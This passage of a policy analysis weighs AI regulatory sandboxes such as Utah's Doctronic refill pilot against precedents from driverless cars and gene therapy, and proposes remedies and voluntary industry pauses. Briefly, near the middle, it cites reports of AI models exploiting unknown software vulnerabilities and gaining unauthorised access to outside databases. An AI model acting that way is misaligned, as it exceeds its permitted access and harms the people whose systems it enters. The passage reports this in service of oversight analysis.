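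The chance that **the company pauses first** is perhaps two in three. Uber, Swiss Post and Amazon each voluntarily suspended drives or flights after an accident. Cruise kept driving for three weeks until California suspended it, and Sarepta initially refused to stop shipping Elevidys. The difference seems to be how much the company would lose by pausing. A start-up with a few hundred patients in a pilot loses little revenue by stopping, and it needs the state's goodwill to continue. OpenAI kept ChatGPT running after Tumbler Ridge and said it had strengthened the safeguards. Any company would probably do the same with a product that hundreds of millions of people use.

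It is even more likely, at about four in five, that **the host will keep the programme**. Arizona, California and Japan all first acted against the operator involved. A sandbox makes this easier because each company has its own contract, so the host can end one without affecting the others. The prediction would fail if several participants had built their products on the same model and the model was at fault. A sensible host would then stop every pilot with the same risk, as the FDA did with adenovirus in 1999.

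The prediction that **lasting conditions will come from outside the office running the sandbox** is less certain. After Tempe, the proposals for Arizona came from the NTSB, and the state adopted almost none of them. Utah has already gone further without a death. Its office changed Doctronic's terms after the medical board objected, and wrote an automatic pause into later agreements. The board is a state body but not part of the office, so this only partly counts against the prediction. It would be refuted if Utah extended the pause to all its pilots after an injury, without a lawsuit or federal order prompting the decision. The prediction is only slightly more likely than not to hold.

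The prediction about closure rests on the fewest cases. China halted commercial immune-cell therapy after a hospital sold a dying man an unproven treatment, and the XCell-Center's closure posed little threat to the German economy. Cruise and Penn withheld information and were penalised, but California kept its permit programme and US gene therapy trials continued. Local interests therefore probably affect closure more than candour does. An AI company can serve a state's patients without employing many people there, so closing a sandbox would hurt the state less than closing Phoenix's testing industry would have. Patients who rely on the service could make closure harder, as they did in Italy.

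### Where cars and drugs are a poor guide

The analogy is weakest on causation. After the Tempe crash, investigators could replay what Uber's software detected and calculate when it should have braked. A chatbot's log records what it wrote, but not what the user would have done without it. In a suicide or a shooting, the death also depends on a person's own decisions, and defendants will dispute every step of the causal argument.

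With medical AI, officials would learn almost nothing from the first patient death, because some patients would have died anyway. If, for illustration, 1% of patients on long-term medicines die in an ordinary year, then the 1,250 patients in the first two phases of Utah's Doctronic pilot would have 12 or 13 deaths a year even if the AI made no mistakes.

Suppose a fault raises the death rate by a tenth, from 1% to 1.1%. The table compares the extra deaths with the standard deviation, which measures how much the yearly number of deaths varies by chance. For rare, independent events, the standard deviation is the square root of the expected number.

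| Patients followed for a year | Deaths expected without the fault | Extra deaths from the fault | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,250 | 12.5 | 1.25 | 3.5 |
| 10,000 | 100 | 10 | 10 |
| 40,000 | 400 | 40 | 20 |

Even with 40,000 patients, the excess in deaths would be only twice the normal variation, and officials would have to know the ordinary death rate exactly. Examining individual cases is more promising because a reviewer can identify a failure from a single case, such as the AI renewing a medicine despite an answer that should have prevented the renewal.

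**Harm can also fall outside the host's territory.** The people who died in Tumbler Ridge lived in British Columbia, while OpenAI is based in San Francisco. The province's premier, David Eby, said OpenAI had walked away from mediation, according to The Canadian Press' *Eby blames OpenAI for new Tumbler Ridge lawsuits* (2026). British Columbia has since sued in a federal court in California, as Law360's *British Columbia Joins In Blaming OpenAI In School Shooting* reports. By contrast, Uber's victim was in the state whose governor had invited the company, so the governor had to answer for the death.

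Utah's pilots serve patients in Utah, so the people at risk mostly live in the state that hosts the pilots. If a sandbox helped a developer train a frontier model, the host could gain jobs and prestige while most of the people at risk lived elsewhere. The host's voters would then have less reason to demand a strict response to a fatal incident.

**Many products can use the same model.** If a fault in a model harms a patient in one pilot, a prescription service in another state or a tutoring app may have the same fault. The state knows which company signed its agreement but may not know who else uses the model. A sandbox could record the exact model and version each product uses, as the FDA's files did with gene therapy vectors, and require companies to report any change.

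Even with such a record, a local stop leaves the model running elsewhere. Ending a company's waiver in Utah would not affect the same model in Texas, or prevent a Utah patient from asking a general chatbot the same medical question with no physician checking the answer. A narrow stop may achieve little. In the extreme case of Tumbler Ridge, OpenAI closed the shooter's account and she opened another.

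**The most important difference is that the first serious incident could be far worse than a single death.** A self-driving car can kill a handful of people at once. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), written for the Carnegie Endowment, notes that AI models have already found and exploited unknown software vulnerabilities and gained unauthorised access to outside databases. Someone who used such a model against a hospital network or a power grid could harm many people in one attack.

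A record of small incidents would be misleading. Suppose that 999 of every 1,000 serious incidents kill one person and the other kills 10,000. The average is about 11 deaths per incident, but there is a 90% chance (0.999¹⁰⁰) that the first 100 incidents include no catastrophe. In that case, a host that based its rules on its record would prepare for one death per incident, about one-eleventh of the true average.

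Changing course after the first death is a tolerable way to learn how to regulate refill services and driverless cars. When the potential harm is catastrophic, the checks have to come before release, and in the United States they are still mostly voluntary. A federal order of June 2026 invites companies to submit frontier models for government assessment up to 30 days before releasing them to trusted partners. The order forbids mandatory licensing, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *How AI’s Soft Law Sandcastles Can Become Hard Law Skyscrapers* (2026).

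### Safe learning or a stake in the firm's success?

Supporters of sandboxes start from a real dilemma, which Ziosi and colleagues describe as a choice between acting early, which may entrench ineffective rules, and waiting while serious risks go unaddressed. A sandbox lets officials gather evidence on a small scale. They see data that a company on the open market would keep to itself, and they can tighten the terms before the product reaches everyone.

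Utah's experience supports this argument. While physicians were still checking each renewal, the state found that its drug list included a heart medicine too risky to renew this way, and that Doctronic's terms of service undermined patients' legal rights. Arizona learned nothing comparable about Uber in 2017 because it had no one to ask. If Doctronic had launched nationally without an agreement, those faults might have been discovered only after an injury.

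The counterargument is that a host that recruits a company, waives rules for it and announces a partnership will find it hard to admit a mistake. Utah's officials took no more than a day to refuse the medical board's request for a suspension, then conceded several of the board's points two weeks later. An office whose budget and reputation depend on successful pilots has a motive to interpret ambiguous evidence favorably, even if its staff are honest. The FAA has had a similar conflict in spaceflight, which it must both promote and regulate.

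A related worry is that the companies themselves hold the evidence. Tim Marple, formerly of OpenAI's investigations team, complained to Bond that only people who profit from AI examine AI companies' safety systems. He was talking about self-regulation in general, but his point also applies to a pilot in which the company's own physicians judge whether its AI was right.

On balance, the argument for learning is the stronger one for products like Doctronic's, where errors are mostly reversible and a physician can take over, provided someone outside the sandbox office sees the data. It is much weaker for frontier models that could cause a catastrophe, because a small trial with well-behaved users reveals little about what a hostile user could do with them.

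### Which remedy fixes which failure

Several changes to sandbox agreements could help, and each addresses a failure that has already occurred.

| Earlier failure | Remedy | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers at many institutions reported harm late or not at all | A deadline for reporting harm | The company may never hear about the injury |
| Officials could act after an accident but did not | Automatic suspension | Someone still has to recognise the event as serious |
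| The body that approved a test also judged its failure | An investigator independent of the host | It can usually only recommend changes |
| A suspended company had no stated way back | Published restart conditions | They may miss the real fault |
| A company's terms limited what an injured person could recover | Compulsory insurance | A catastrophe could exceed any policy |

A reporting deadline imposes little burden and should be the minimum. Doctronic's agreement doesn't have one. The 24-hour deadline in Utah's newer agreements would be reasonable if companies can report an incident before they know its cause. Many cases would still go unreported with only a deadline, so hospitals, pharmacists and families need a way to report directly to the state. Someone must also compare the reports and notice when they stop coming, since gene therapy researchers largely ignored NIH's strict reporting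 rule in the 1990s.

**Automatic suspension** avoids relying on officials who might not use their power to suspend, as the FAA did not after the SpaceShipTwo crash. It works best when the product has a safe fallback, such as the physician review in Utah's newer pilots. It would suit a general-purpose chatbot less well, since millions of people would lose the service and some would move to a less careful competitor.

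The trigger also has to suit the product. If it were "any death of a user", a refill service would have to stop every few weeks over deaths unrelated to the AI. A better trigger would be a serious injury that a treating clinician suspects the renewal caused, or any renewal that breaks one of the system's safety rules.

An independent investigator would probably do the most good, and it is the remedy that sandboxes most clearly lack. The NTSB had no stake in Arizona's programme and said the state's oversight was insufficient, whereas the fullest public account of Cruise's briefings came from a law firm Cruise had hired. An AI investigator would need the conversation logs, the exact version of the model and the company's internal safety discussions. The sandbox agreement should require the company to preserve all of this from the moment it learns of harm.

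Arizona ignored the NTSB's main recommendations, so having an independent investigator isn't enough. The host could at least commit in advance to answer each recommendation publicly within 90 days, and to admit no new participants to that kind of pilot until it has.

**Published restart conditions** let a company plan and let the public tell whether officials gave in to pressure. Uber had none in Arizona, and Waymo has only vague ones in California. A host can write general conditions beforehand, such as an explanation of the cause and a test showing that the fix works, and add specific ones after the investigation. It should not treat a long list of completed tasks as proof of safety, because the French team added an age limit before restarting its X-SCID trial and a third boy still fell ill.

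**Insurance** would give someone outside the host and the company a financial reason to check the product, and it would let an injured patient collect damages even if a start-up went bankrupt. But insurers would have little data for setting premiums. If one renewal in 100,000 led to a claim the size of Cruise's $8 million settlement, an insurer would need to charge $80 per renewal just to cover its losses. If one in ten million did, it would need to charge 80 cents. The first 1,250 renewals would almost certainly produce no claims at either rate, so insurers could not tell from early results which premium was right.

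An insurer might demand better evidence, which would be useful, or refuse cover and end the pilot. A state could start by requiring a modest minimum of cover and raise it as the number of patients grows. No private policy would cover a catastrophe of the size that California's frontier law describes, so insurance would only compensate people for ordinary injuries.

Utah could add the deadline and the automatic pause to its refill agreements almost immediately, since it has already written both terms for acne and physical therapy. An independent investigator would be harder to set up, because a single state has too few pilots to justify a permanent staff. Several states could share an investigator, or the federal government could provide one.

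### Pauses that companies choose for themselves

A company can stop its model everywhere at once, which no state can do. On 30 November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced several voluntary restraints. The company has paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures can keep up, as Eadicicco (2026) reported in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. It has also delayed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks. It will wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using that model for research into more capable ones.

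Uber, Swiss Post and Waymo paused after something had gone wrong. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports Amodei's statement that no security incident or credible concern about one lay behind the training delay. If that is right, the delay was not a response to a first incident, and it is closer to what catastrophic risks require. It is also some evidence that companies in a race sometimes slow down before anyone is hurt.

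It is hard to judge how much the pause hurt Anthropic. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" when leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. But Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* that the company's shares rose roughly 7% when the market opened. One morning's trading in a newly listed company suggests that investors were not alarmed, but it doesn't show that caution is good for business.

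Critics doubt that Anthropic is the best advocate for restraint. Days before Anthropic's stock market debut, a coalition organised by the Center for AI Safety declared that the company was not a safe AI lab. Some safety researchers argue that it has pushed the industry closer to recursive self-improvement, in which AI models build more capable successors. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei responds that a leading company can draw others towards safer practices, and that stopping development altogether is "both infeasible and undesirable".

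The company decides when its own pause ends, and it said it could extend the training delay if it is not satisfied with its progress by January. Waymo's experience is a warning, because its cars repeated their error a few months after it decided to resume freeway rides. Waymo had every reason to get the correction right, but an outside check on the restart might have caught what it missed.

Anthropic has begun working with outside evaluators who have access similar to an employee's. They could provide such a check if they were free to publish their findings and the company had to explain any decision to restart over their objections. Without these conditions, they resemble Utah's medical board, which could see the problem but could only write a letter about it.

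A voluntary pause also leaves competitors free to continue. Amodei wants legislation partly for this reason, and argues that a federal law should set a minimum that states can exceed. His proposal includes a waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a company could use a significantly more powerful model to develop the next one. Anthropic is prepared to try a 14-day wait on its own.
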